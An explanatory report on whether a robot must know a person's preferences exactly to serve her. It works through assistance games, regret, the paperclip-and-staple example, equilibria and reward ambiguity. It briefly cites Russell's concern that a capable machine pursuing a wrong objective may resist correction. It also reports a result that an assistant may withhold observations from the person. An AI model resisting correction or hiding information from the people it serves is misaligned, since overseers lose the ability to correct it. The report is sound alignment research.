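# Must a robot know a person's preferences exactly to act on them as well as possible?

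## The question and the terms it needs

Robots and software assistants act on behalf of people whose preferences they cannot observe. They have to infer those preferences from what a person does and says, and usually many different preferences fit the evidence. Much of the research on this problem, known as preference learning and value alignment, looks for better ways to find out what people want. This report asks the narrower question of whether a robot has to find out exactly. If it can serve a person just as well while several possibilities remain open, some of the effort spent narrowing them down doesn't help that person. Otherwise, the robot's uncertainty leaves the person worse off, and we would like to know by how much.

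The question matters in practice in robotics. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes a controller for a robot arm that a user steers by joystick towards a bite of food on a plate. Most earlier systems predicted which bite the user wanted and helped only once the prediction reached a confidence threshold. In the feeding experiment, a system of that type took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the threshold and helped for an average of 31% of the time. The new controller kept a probability for every bite and chose the movement with the lowest expected remaining cost. It turned the fork the right way and moved towards all the bites at once. Users commented that this early help was the most useful because that part of the task took the longest. They also reached their goals faster and with less joystick work.

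How much a robot arm can help before it knows which of two bites the user wants depends on where its hand is. If the hand is well back from both, moving forward helps with either one. If the hand is directly between them, no movement helps with both, and the arm can do little until it has more evidence.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Let the preference parameter θ (theta) encode what the person wants. She knows θ and the robot does not. The robot has a belief, meaning a set of probabilities over the possible values of θ.

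A designer might ask the robot for identification, which means ending up with the true θ as the only remaining candidate. The designer might instead ask for the belief-optimal action, the action with the highest expected value given the robot's belief. Or the designer might ask the robot to do as well as an informed robot, an imagined machine with the same abilities that knows θ.

A robot choosing from a finite list of actions always has a belief-optimal one, meaning one that is best given what it believes about the person's preferences. Sometimes it still can't do as well as a robot that knows those preferences exactly. Identifying the preferences is one way to do as well, and the open question is when the robot can do so without identifying them.

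A small example shows how the aims differ. The robot can take one of three actions, the person has one of two possible preferences, and the robot gives each preference a probability of one half.

| Action | Worth under preference 1 | Worth under preference 2 | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| c | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The robot should choose c, although a robot that knew the person's preference never would. The informed robot would take a under preference 1 and b under preference 2, and the person would get 10 either way. The real robot reasons correctly but leaves her 2 short because it doesn't know which preference she has. If it guessed and took a, she would get either 10 or nothing, which is 5 short on average.

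If p is the probability the robot assigns to preference 1, then a is worth 10p on average, b is worth 10(1 − p), and c is worth 8 regardless. Action c is therefore the best choice for every p between 0.2 and 0.8. A robot that goes from 50% to 70% confidence in preference 1 has learned something about the person but should still choose c. At 90% it should switch to a, for an expected worth of 9, and accept a one-in-ten chance that she gets nothing.

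If we change the row for c so that c is worth 10 under both preferences, the robot can take c and do as well for the person as an informed robot could, even though it still doesn't know which preference is hers. So the robot doesn't always need to identify the person's preference to act on it as well as possible. It is harder to say which real problems resemble the altered table and which resemble the original.

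### Reward, policy and regret

The numbers in the table come from a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or step a number, higher for what the person prefers. The parameter θ determines which reward function is hers. θ can be a single number or something much more complex, such as the set of tests that a finished program should pass (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025, *AssistanceZero*). A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The table has only one situation, so the robot's policy is its choice of row.

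Regret is how much less the person gets from the real robot than she would from the informed robot:

regret = value of the informed robot's policy under the true θ − value of the real robot's policy under the true θ

In the original table, the regret of c is 2 under either preference. The regret of a is 0 under preference 1 and 10 under preference 2.

Expected values average across preferences, so the numbers in the two columns must share a scale. Multiplying every value in the second column by 100 doesn't change what the informed robot does, since a is still best under preference 1 and b under preference 2. But the uncertain robot at even odds switches to b, which now has an expected worth of 500, while c has only 404. The belief-optimal action therefore depends on how the robot's model scales one possible preference relative to another, which can't be determined from rankings of outcomes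 within each preference.

The word "regret" has other uses in this literature. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who interact over many rounds. They define "assistance regret" against the best pair of policies for the two in hindsight. In that ideal pair, the assistant still sees only the person's action. If she has two actions and five possible preferences, her action cannot distinguish all five, so an assistant could match the ideal pair and still do worse than the informed robot. Their algorithms are also designed to achieve only a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the ideal pair's reward. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. An algorithm whose assistance regret vanishes may therefore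 still have considerable regret in the sense used here.

### Why build a machine that starts out ignorant

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people who program an objective into a machine can seldom specify it completely and correctly, and that a capable machine pursuing a wrong objective may resist correction. He proposes instead that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, and that it should begin uncertain about what they are, with human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. A central question about such a machine's usefulness is therefore how well it can act before it learns θ.

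Russell adds that if no further evidence about the person's preferences can ever arrive, the robot may average the possible objectives and pursue the average as though it were certain. In the original table the averages are 5, 5 and 8, so the robot takes c. This shortcut fails when evidence may still arrive. A robot that could hear the person's answer before acting would get her 10 instead of 8. Averaging also gives the wrong value for the options of waiting, asking or letting her switch the robot off.

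### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with Russell among them, turned this picture into a formal model. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a robot, and these parts:

- a set S of states the world can be in;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the robot;
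- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible values of θ, with a reward function R that takes the state, both actions and θ and returns a number;
- a starting distribution P₀ over the first state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

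The game starts with a random state and a random value of θ. The person sees both, but the robot sees only the state. At each step, the two players see the current state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. Both receive the same reward. Their goal is to find a pair of policies that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards.

The assistance game differs from plain inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, because the person and the robot share a reward. A robot that watches someone in the morning can infer that she wants coffee. If it adopts her reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. In the assistance game, it is rewarded when she gets coffee. She also has a reason to teach the robot, since she gains from what it learns.

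Lawrence Chan, who worked on a variant of the model as a student, writes in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* that the goal was a policy that properly assists, and never to learn the correct reward and then optimise it. The model does not require the robot to identify θ. A robot that plays well may come to identify θ, but only if knowing θ helps the person.

### Why the belief is enough

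Over a long game the robot might see thousands of states and actions, but it can forget nearly all of them and still act optimally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, except that the person's policy also depends on θ itself, which she knows.

The proof turns the two-player game into a problem for one decision-maker, an imagined coordinator who sees everything that both players see but does not see θ. Before each move, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a list that pairs every possible θ with an action. The person follows the entry for her own θ. Because the coordinator wrote the list, the coordinator can infer from the person's action which values of θ have become more likely and which have been ruled out. The coordinator's problem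 is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of one agent that acts step by step without seeing the whole state. The whole state here is the world state together with θ. With 100 world states and 5 possible preferences, there are 500 such pairs, and the number does not grow as the game goes on. In POMDPs generally, the probabilities over the hidden state contain all the information from the past that is relevant to the future.

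The small table illustrates this. Suppose the person sometimes makes a gesture that is twice as likely under preference 1 as under preference 2, and that each gesture is independent of the last given her preference. The robot starts with odds of 1 to 1 between the two preferences. One gesture raises the odds of preference 1 to 2 to 1, a probability of about 0.67, and c is still best. A second raises them to 4 to 1, or 0.8, where a and c tie. After a third, the odds are 8 to 1, a is worth about 8.9, and the robot should take it. The robot needs only the current odds to choose, so it can discard the record of when the gestures came and what happened in between.

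In this theorem, "optimal" means the best the pair can do when the robot starts without knowing θ, counting the effect of each action on what the robot will learn later. The theorem extends the belief-optimal action from a single choice to a whole course of play. It does not guarantee zero regret. In a game that consists only of the original table, with no chance for the person to signal, the optimal robot takes c and its regret is 2. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, explain that if the robot also knew the goal, it and the person could plan as a single agent with two bodies, and the value of that plan is the standard for comparison.

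The theorem also assumes that the players can agree on their policies before the person learns θ, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves call infeasible in reality. This assumption matters because the robot can treat a gesture as evidence only if it knows when the person would make it. The reduction makes the problem exponentially easier than general two-player problems of this kind, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that solving it exactly is still intractable in most cases.

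### What the robot cannot see

The 2016 model is partially observable only in that the robot does not know θ; it sees the physical world perfectly. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies the separate case where the person, the robot or both also have an incomplete view of the world. In that case, even an assistant that fully shares the person's goals may sometimes do best to withhold an observation from her, because doing so conveys something more important. Regret in such a setting need not come from ignorance of her preferences.

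The basic model also assumes that the person knows θ. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan et al., 2019), the person instead learns what she likes by trying things, and the robot sees her choices but not how much she enjoyed them.

The model relies on many idealisations, and Hadfield-Menell told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. Chan, looking back, is more critical, saying that the formalism proved too hard to apply directly to large models and that few people built on it. But Laidlaw and colleagues had already applied the model in a fairly complicated setting in 2025. They trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of the game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goal structures, far too many to list or tell apart one by one. Some of the work, such as digging a foundation, requires very little knowledge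 of the goal, while the final decorations require a lot.

In 1,000 test episodes, a simulated builder working alone completed about 71% of the house with 200 placing and breaking actions. With the assistant, the pair completed about 80%, and the builder needed only 158 actions. These figures compare having the assistant with having none. Measuring regret would require comparing it with an assistant that had seen the plan, which would presumably have done better still, especially on the decorations.

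## A worked example with paperclips and staples

To measure regret exactly, we need a game small enough that we can work out by hand what an informed robot would do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe one in their 2016 paper. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person's preference parameter θ is a number between 0 and 1. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so at θ = 0.3 she values a paperclip at 0.3 and a staple at 0.7. At first, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely.

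The person moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the game ends. Her two items add little to the total, so her move matters mainly because it is the robot's only evidence about θ.

For the robot, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − θ), 90 paperclips are worth 90θ, and 50 of each is worth 50 regardless of θ. A robot that knows θ therefore makes staples when θ is below 4/9 (0.444), paperclips when θ is above 5/9 (0.556), and 50 of each in between. It would do equally well if it knew only which of these three ranges θ was in. The person has three possible moves, so she might be able to use them to tell the real robot which range θ is in.

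If the robot learned nothing from her, it would make 50 of each, because 90 of either kind is worth only 45 on average. Averaged over all values of θ, she would get 17.8 less value than from a robot that knew θ.

### Acting on the average

After the person's move, the robot has one action left and will get no more evidence, so it can safely use Russell's shortcut of averaging the possible objectives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot should act as if θ were equal to the mean of its belief. Suppose the robot sees the person make two staples and concludes that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3. The mean is 1/6. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each is worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot should make 90 staples.

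The theorem extends a result by Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which has a short proof. Take any policy and count how often the robot can expect to visit each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of this count times the reward there. The counts depend on the policy and on how the world works, but not on the reward function. If w(π) is the list of counts for policy π, and R is the list of rewards, then

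expected value of π = average of w(π) · R = w(π) · (average of R)

So the policy that is best for the average reward function has the highest expected value. It also has the lowest expected regret, since the informed robot's value doesn't depend on what the real robot does. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same fact and adds that if the lowest expected regret is zero, this policy is best for every reward function the robot still considers possible.

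The robot has to average the reward function, which does not always give the same result as calculating the reward at the average θ. In the office-supplies game the results are the same because rewards are linear in θ. If a paperclip were worth θ² instead, its average worth under the robot's starting belief would be 1/3, while plugging in the mean θ of 1/2 would give 1/4.

The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports an objection to averaging by Choi and Kim, who showed that the best policy for the average reward function may be inconsistent with what the person did. The average includes many reward functions that don't fit her behaviour. This is a serious problem if the aim is to explain her behaviour. But if the robot aims to serve her and its belief is sound, no other policy, including copying her, has a higher expected value than the best policy for the average. *PAC Apprenticeship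 Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a robot that knows enough can outperform the person it learned from by avoiding mistakes she sometimes makes.

A designer who cares more about bad outcomes than average ones has a better reason to reject the rule. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows a robot to be judged by a risk-averse criterion such as conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst cases. Suppose the robot believes that θ is between 0 and 1/2. Making 90 staples is worth 67.5 on average, but only 47.25 in the worst tenth of cases. Making 50 of each is always worth 50. A robot judged by its worst tenth of cases should therefore make 50 of each, although 90 staples are worth more at the mean value of θ.

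### Three ways for the person to choose

How much the robot learns depends on how the person decides what to make. The 2016 paper gives the rules of the game and the ranges of θ in the examples below, but not the losses, which can be calculated from the rules. Each loss is the regret, counting her two items as well as the robot's. It is measured against the case where the robot already knows θ, so the person has nothing to teach it and can make the two items she values most. In that case, they produce items worth at least 51 to her in total for any θ, and 69.3 on average.

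Suppose first that she ignores the robot and maximises the value of her own two items. She makes two staples when θ is below 1/2, two paperclips when it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 1/2. A robot that sees two staples has a belief about θ with mean 1/4 and makes 90 staples, which is best if θ is at most 4/9. Between 4/9 and 1/2, making 50 of each would be better by 90θ − 40, which rises from 0 to 5. The average shortfall there is 2.5, and this range covers 1/18 of the possible values, so it adds 5/36 to the average loss. Paperclips add the same amount just above 1/2, making the average loss 5/18, or about 0.28.

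To illustrate the theorem about means, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a person who divides the values of θ into equal thirds. She makes two staples below 1/3, one of each between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips above that. They use this policy for comparison and don't recommend it. The robot responds with 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. It now makes the mixed batch too often. Between 1/3 and 4/9, staples would have been better by 40 − 90θ, which falls from 10 to 0. This loss averages 5 over 1/9 of the values, which adds 5/9 to the overall average loss, or 10/9 with the paperclip side included. She also loses an average of 1/18 on her own output by making one of each. The total is 7/6, or about 1.17, over four times the loss when she ignored the robot.

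She does best if she takes the robot's response into account. If she makes two staples and the robot follows with 90, the total is worth 92(1 − θ). If she makes one of each and the robot follows with 50 of each, the total is worth 51. The two totals are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446, so she should switch from two staples to one of each there. By the same reasoning, she should switch to two paperclips at 51/92, or about 0.554. The robot's responses are still its best ones, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone, and the pair of policies is an equilibrium.

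At θ = 0.49, for example, she slightly prefers staples and would make two if she were alone. Making one of each is worth 0.02 less to her, but it leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

In this equilibrium the loss is 0 up to θ = 4/9, rises to 5/46 (about 0.11) at 41/92, and falls back to 0 at 1/2. The loss averages 5/92 between 4/9 and 1/2, a range that covers 1/18 of the values of θ. The paperclip side adds the same amount, so the overall average loss is 5/828, or about 0.006. This is 1/46 of the average loss when she ignored the robot.

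| How she chooses | Where she switches | Average loss | Worst loss | Values of θ where the robot acts differently from an informed one | Average variance of the robot's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises her own output | 1/2 | 0.28 | 5 | 11% | 0.021 |
| Equal thirds | 1/3 and 2/3 | 1.17 | 10.33 | 22% | 0.009 |
| Equilibrium | 41/92 and 51/92 | 0.006 | 0.11 | 0.24% | 0.015 |

Much of the earlier work on learning from people assumed that they demonstrate a task as an expert would, by doing it as well as possible for its own sake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the office-supplies game to show that this can be a poor way to teach. Even when the robot interprets the person's moves as expert demonstrations, she can do better by giving a different kind of demonstration. In a larger assistance game involving recipes, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse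 Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise found that the person's best move could be to wait, which would make no sense if she were working alone.

### A more precise belief can be less useful

The last column of the table shows how spread out the robot's belief is after it sees her move. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width w, the variance is w²/12. Equal thirds give the smallest average variance of any division into three ranges. A designer who judged the robot by how precisely it had learned θ would therefore choose equal thirds, even though the person would lose more than under either of the other two policies in the table.

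The thirds divide the range of θ in the wrong places. At θ = 1/3, staples are still better by 10, so an informed robot is far from switching actions. Dividing there separates values of θ that call for the same action, and the middle third contains values that call for different actions.

In the equilibrium, a robot that sees two staples knows only that θ is between 0 and 0.446, but making 90 staples is best for nearly all of those values. If it sees one paperclip and one staple, θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, and making 50 of each is best throughout that range. In this second case the robot has decision-sufficient information, meaning that it still doesn't know θ exactly but has an action that is best for every value still possible.

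The same distinction applies to asking questions. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a robot that already knows one action is worse than another in some state. More questions about the rewards there might make its estimates more accurate, but wouldn't necessarily help it choose.

The robot's mistakes account for only about 2% of the loss that remains in the equilibrium, or about 0.00013 on average. The other 98% comes from the person making one of each when she would rather have two of a kind. She accepts this small loss because the robot doesn't already know θ.

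### Russell's version of the game

*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) retells the game with a person called Harriet and a robot called Robbie, and the values of one paperclip and one staple add up to a dollar. If Harriet values paperclips at 45¢ and staples at 55¢, she would make two staples on her own, worth $1.10. With Robbie watching, she makes one of each, worth $1.00. Robbie then makes 50 of each, worth $50.00, instead of 90 staples, worth $49.50, so she loses 10¢ on the items she makes but gains 50¢ on the items Robbie makes.

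Russell concludes that Robbie never learns Harriet's preferences exactly but "acts just as he would if he did know her preferences exactly." The first claim is correct, and the second is almost correct. Suppose Harriet values a paperclip at 44.5¢. This is just below the point where she switches to making one of each, so she makes two staples and Robbie makes 90 more, worth $49.95. If he had known her preferences, he would have made 50 of each, worth $50.00. Robbie makes a worse choice than he would with exact knowledge for only about 0.24% of the possible values of θ, and the largest loss is 11¢.

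The mismatch exists because Harriet counts the value of her own two items as well as Robbie's when she decides where to switch. If her items had no value except as a signal, she would switch at exactly 4/9 and 5/9, and Robbie's action would always match the informed robot's.

Russell also states that the game has only one equilibrium. In an endnote, he finds it by starting with a Harriet who considers only her own output, working out Robbie's best response, then Harriet's best response to that, and so on. Robbie's responses never change, so the process stops after Harriet revises her policy once. This shows that the resulting pair of policies is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one.

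There are other equilibria. Suppose Robbie makes 90 staples when he sees two paperclips, and 90 paperclips when he sees two staples. Harriet's best response is to use the same backwards code. She makes two paperclips when θ is below 39/88 (about 0.443), two staples when it is above 49/88 (about 0.557), and one of each in between. Robbie is then right to interpret her moves backwards. Neither can gain by switching alone, although they lose about 0.99 on average, compared with 0.006 in Russell's equilibrium. The 2016 paper more carefully describes its solution as the optimal equilibrium.

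If Harriet used the backwards code while Robbie expected the ordinary one, the average loss would be about 45, roughly two and a half times the loss if Robbie ignored her completely. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the same danger for a robot helping someone who is still finding out which option is best. A shared code can let that robot learn as well as possible, but results can be arbitrarily bad if the two use different codes. Russell's conclusion assumes, as he says, that Harriet is playing correctly. When there is more than one equilibrium, she must also play the one Robbie expects.

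### Teaching a robot to navigate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested whether teaching helps in a problem too large to solve by hand. For the first half of the available time, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid while it learned from her path. The robot then started from a random position and moved on its own. The reward at each square depended on either 3 or 10 features, each centred on a known point on the map, and θ gave the weight of each feature. The robot inferred these weights with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method that assumes people usually choose paths with high rewards.

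One type of demonstrator maximised her own reward. In an example with two good areas on the map, she went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned where the highest reward was but little else. The other type would accept less reward to show the robot a more informative path. She first worked out which features the robot would expect to see, on average, from someone with her θ, then chose a path that balanced high reward against similarity to those features. In the same example, she visited both good areas. This method only approximates the best way to teach, because calculating how each possible path would affect regret required too much computation.

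They drew 500 random values of θ and tried both types of demonstration on each. The instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures, and the differences were very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The main measure was the regret of the robot's policy once it acted alone, which leaves out whatever the person gave up while teaching. The second compared the inferred rewards with the true ones, and the third compared the paths that each set of rewards would make likely. No human volunteers took part, so the experiment shows that such teaching works when the person follows the algorithm, but it doesn't show whether people teach this way.

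A follow-up varied how close to optimal the robot expected the person to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from the person's path. One that expected perfect behaviour couldn't learn much either, because many values of θ have the same best path. The office-supplies game has the same problem when the person maximises her own output. She almost never makes one of each, so the robot almost never gets the signal that would lead it to make a mixed batch.

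The three measures were only weakly related. Their Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that reaches 1 when measures move together perfectly, was 0.47. If the authors first put the measures on a common scale, that implies an average pairwise correlation of about 0.23. This figure alone doesn't show that error in the learned rewards is a poor guide to regret, because it combines all three pairs and the weakest link could be between the two measures of error. But another result suggests that error and regret behave differently. The advantage of instructive demonstrations on both error measures was larger with 3 features than with 10, and the authors report no such difference for regret.

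## When partial information is exactly enough

In the office-supplies game, a robot that sees one paperclip and one staple doesn't know θ, but it knows that 50 of each is best for every value θ could still have. More generally, each θ that is still possible has a set of best actions. If one action is in every set, the robot can take it and have zero regret whichever θ is true. If no action is in every set, whatever the robot does will be worse than the best action under at least one possible θ. In a problem with many steps, the sets contain policies instead of actions.

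The table below shows two ways to get this wrong.

| Action | Worth under preference 1 | Worth under preference 2 | Worth under preference 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| b | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose first that the robot has ruled out preference 3. The best actions are a and b under preference 1, and b and c under preference 2, so b is best under both. But many learning methods look for one reward function that fits the evidence and then optimise it. A robot using such a method might settle on preference 1, find that a and b tie, and take a. If the person has preference 2, she gets nothing. The robot had enough information to guarantee her 10 by taking b, but it considered only one of the two preferences that were still possible.

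Averaging avoids this mistake. A robot that is 99% sure of preference 1 expects a to be worth 9.9 and b to be worth 10, so it takes b. Maximising expected value also minimises expected regret, so a robot that gives some probability to every θ still possible will always choose an action that is best under all of them, if there is one.

Now suppose the robot hasn't ruled out preference 3. Any two of the three preferences have a best action in common, so a designer who compared them in pairs would find no conflict. But no action is best under all three. If they are equally likely, each action is worth about 6.67 on average and the expected regret is 3.33. The robot can reduce the expected regret to zero by ruling out any one of the preferences.

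In some problems, checking preferences in pairs is enough to show that one action is best for all of them. For example, the actions might be settings on a dial, with each of several preferences having an unbroken range of best settings. If every two of these ranges overlap, then at least one setting lies in all of them.

### Ambiguity and tolerance

So far the robot has been choosing from three actions with a few preferences in mind. For larger problems, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general way to check whether a kind of evidence is good enough for a given use. It treats a kind of evidence as a function f that takes the person's reward function and returns what the robot would eventually learn from an unlimited supply of that evidence. If two reward functions give the same result,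 no amount of this evidence can separate them. Each kind of evidence therefore sorts all possible reward functions into groups that give the same result, and its ambiguity is the group that contains the person's true reward function.

The robot also has a use for the reward function, such as computing the set of best policies. Call this g. It sorts the reward functions too, since two of them belong together if they lead to the same result. The evidence is enough if each of its groups fits inside one of the groups for the intended use:

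f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Skalse and colleagues call the ambiguity that is acceptable for a given use its ambiguity tolerance. One consequence is that later processing can't recover information lost earlier. If the robot first reduces the evidence to a summary that merges two reward functions, it can't separate them again using only that summary.

When g returns the whole set of best actions, this test is stricter than the shared-action condition. Preferences 1 and 2 in the table have different sets of best actions, so evidence that can't separate them fails the test even though b is best under both. Similarly, suppose the person in the office-supplies game makes two staples whenever θ is at most 4/9. The robot can then safely make 90 staples. But when θ is exactly 4/9, a mixed batch is just as good, so the set of best actions is larger than at θ = 0.3, and the evidence fails the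 test because of that one value.

The strict test is right for a robot that picks any compatible reward function and then any action that is best under it. If two compatible reward functions had different sets of best actions, some action would be best under one but not the other. The robot might take that action when the other reward function was the true one.

For a robot that breaks ties more carefully, the designer can have g return a single best action for each reward function, with ties settled in advance. In the table, she would choose b under both preference 1 and preference 2. Some choice of tie-breaks passes the test exactly when the shared-action condition holds, meaning that every group of reward functions the robot can't tell apart from the evidence has a best action in common.

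### What behaviour leaves open

Skalse and colleagues describe ambiguity by listing the changes to a reward function that a given kind of evidence would never reveal. The simplest such change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. The policy that earned the most reward before still earns the most, so a person who always acts optimally would behave the same way.

Another change, potential shaping, moves reward between earlier and later steps. It takes any function Φ that gives each state a number, with zero for states where the task ends, and replaces the reward R for a step from state s to state s′ with

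R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a person can drive straight home, which is worth 10 to her, or stop at a bakery on the way. Arriving at the bakery is worth 4 and getting home from there is worth 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, stopping is worth 4 + 0.9 × 8 = 11.2, so she stops.

Now let Φ be 8 at the bakery and 0 everywhere else. The reward for arriving at the bakery becomes 4 + 0.9 × 8 = 11.2, and the reward for getting home from there becomes 8 − 8 = 0. Stopping is still worth 11.2 and driving straight home is still worth 10. She stops either way, so nobody could tell by watching her drive home whether she mostly looks forward to coming home with the bread, as under the original rewards, or enjoys the bakery and doesn't care about the rest of the trip, as under the new ones.

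This works for any Φ because the Φ terms for intermediate states cancel out. Shaping lowers the total value of every course of action from a given starting state by the same amount, Φ at that state, so it can't change which one is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment.

The 2023 paper adds a change to the reward called S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the state in which a step ends. Suppose a courier leaves a person's parcel at her door half the time and with a neighbour the other half. If she values the door at 10 and the neighbour at 0, using the courier is worth 5 on average. It is also worth 5 if she values the neighbour at 10 and the door at 0. Her decision to use the courier depends only on the average, so a robot can't tell from it where she would like the parcel to go. S′-redistribution also allows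 any change to the reward for a step that can't happen.

Demonstrations by a perfectly optimal person leave even more about her preferences undetermined, because they show which actions are best in each state but not by how much. A robot could assign every state a new long-run value, then choose rewards so that the best actions deliver exactly that value and the others deliver any lower value, and those rewards would still fit everything she did.

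A noisily rational person takes better actions more often, and how much more often depends on how much better they are. If the robot knows how noisy she is, it can infer the strength of her preferences from how often she takes each action. Doubling all her rewards would make her choose the best action more reliably, so the robot could detect the change. It still could not detect potential shaping or S′-redistribution.

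The table summarises the main results. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a comparison is a judgment about which of two trajectories is better.

| Evidence, in unlimited supply | What it leaves open about the reward function | Enough for a best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations in every state, including all tied actions | Any change that keeps the same best actions in each state | Yes |
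| Noisily rational demonstrations in every state | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | Only the rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of parts of trajectories | Positive scaling and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of rewards and leaves zero at zero | Not always |
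| Choices between gambles over whole trajectories | Positive scaling, potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |

A person who never makes a mistake in her comparisons can be less informative than one who does, because a perfect ranking of outcomes doesn't settle which risks are worth taking. Suppose that in the parcel example the robot could also deliver by hand, and the person ranks the door first, delivery by hand second and the neighbour last. If the door is worth 10 and the neighbour 0, her ranking is the same whether delivery by hand is worth 4 or 6. But the courier is worth 5 on average, so the robot should use the courier if delivery by hand is worth 4 and deliver by hand if it is worth 6.

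Noisy comparisons would let the robot learn how much more a person values one trajectory than another. Under the standard model, with its noise parameter set to 1, a person picks the better of two trajectories 73% of the time if their values differ by 1, and 88% of the time if they differ by 2. After enough repetitions, the robot can work out the difference from the percentage. This depends heavily on the person making mistakes in exactly the way the model assumes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people rarely fit such models perfectly.

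Their results also assume unlimited data. They show what a kind of evidence could eventually reveal, but not how much a robot would know after ten demonstrations or a thousand. Within those limits, the last column shows that most kinds of evidence researchers commonly use are enough for the robot to act as well as if it knew the reward function, as long as the environment stays the same.

### Copying what the person does

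When a robot learns from demonstrations by a person who acts optimally, her behaviour is optimal under every reward function that fits it. A robot with the same abilities can therefore copy her policy and have zero regret. It doesn't need to know why she acts as she does, but it needs to have seen what she does in every situation it will face.

The robot will face situations it hasn't seen. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where traffic is different every time and repeating someone's exact movements would be useless. They also point out that even people who drive well find it hard to write down a reward function. A driver weighs speed against following distance, staying off the kerb and many other things, and Abbeel and Ng didn't think they could specify the weights themselves.

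Their method assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car. The features are known and the weights w are not, so w plays the part of θ. For any policy π, let μ(π) be the list of expected feature totals over a drive, with later moments counting for less. Since reward is linear in the features,

value of π = w · μ(π)

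Two policies with the same feature totals therefore have the same value for every possible w. Suppose the features are time in the middle lane and time spent too close to the car in front, and the person's totals are 6 and 1. Her driving is worth 3.9 if her weights are 0.7 and −0.3, and 0.4 if they are 0.2 and −0.8. A robot with totals of 6 and 1 gets the same value as she does in both cases, even if it changes lanes at different times.

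The match can be approximate. If the robot's totals are 6.03 and 1.04, they are a distance of 0.05 from hers, and Abbeel and Ng show that the values then differ by at most 0.05 for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

To find a policy with the right feature totals, the robot starts with an arbitrary policy. It looks for the weights under which the person would outperform every policy found so far by the largest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to its collection. It repeats these steps until no weights give her a margin larger than some small ε. At that point, some mixture of the collected policies has average feature totals within ε of hers. The robot picks one of these policies at random before each drive, with the probabilities that produce those averages.

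The algorithm tries different weights only to find new policies, and Abbeel and Ng say it may not recover the true ones. Their guarantee also doesn't require the person to act optimally. The number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features but not on the number of states. For ten features, a shortfall of at most a tenth of the highest possible total reward, and 95% confidence, their formula gives a worst-case figure of about 12,000 demonstrations. If the true reward isn't exactly a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in that approximation.

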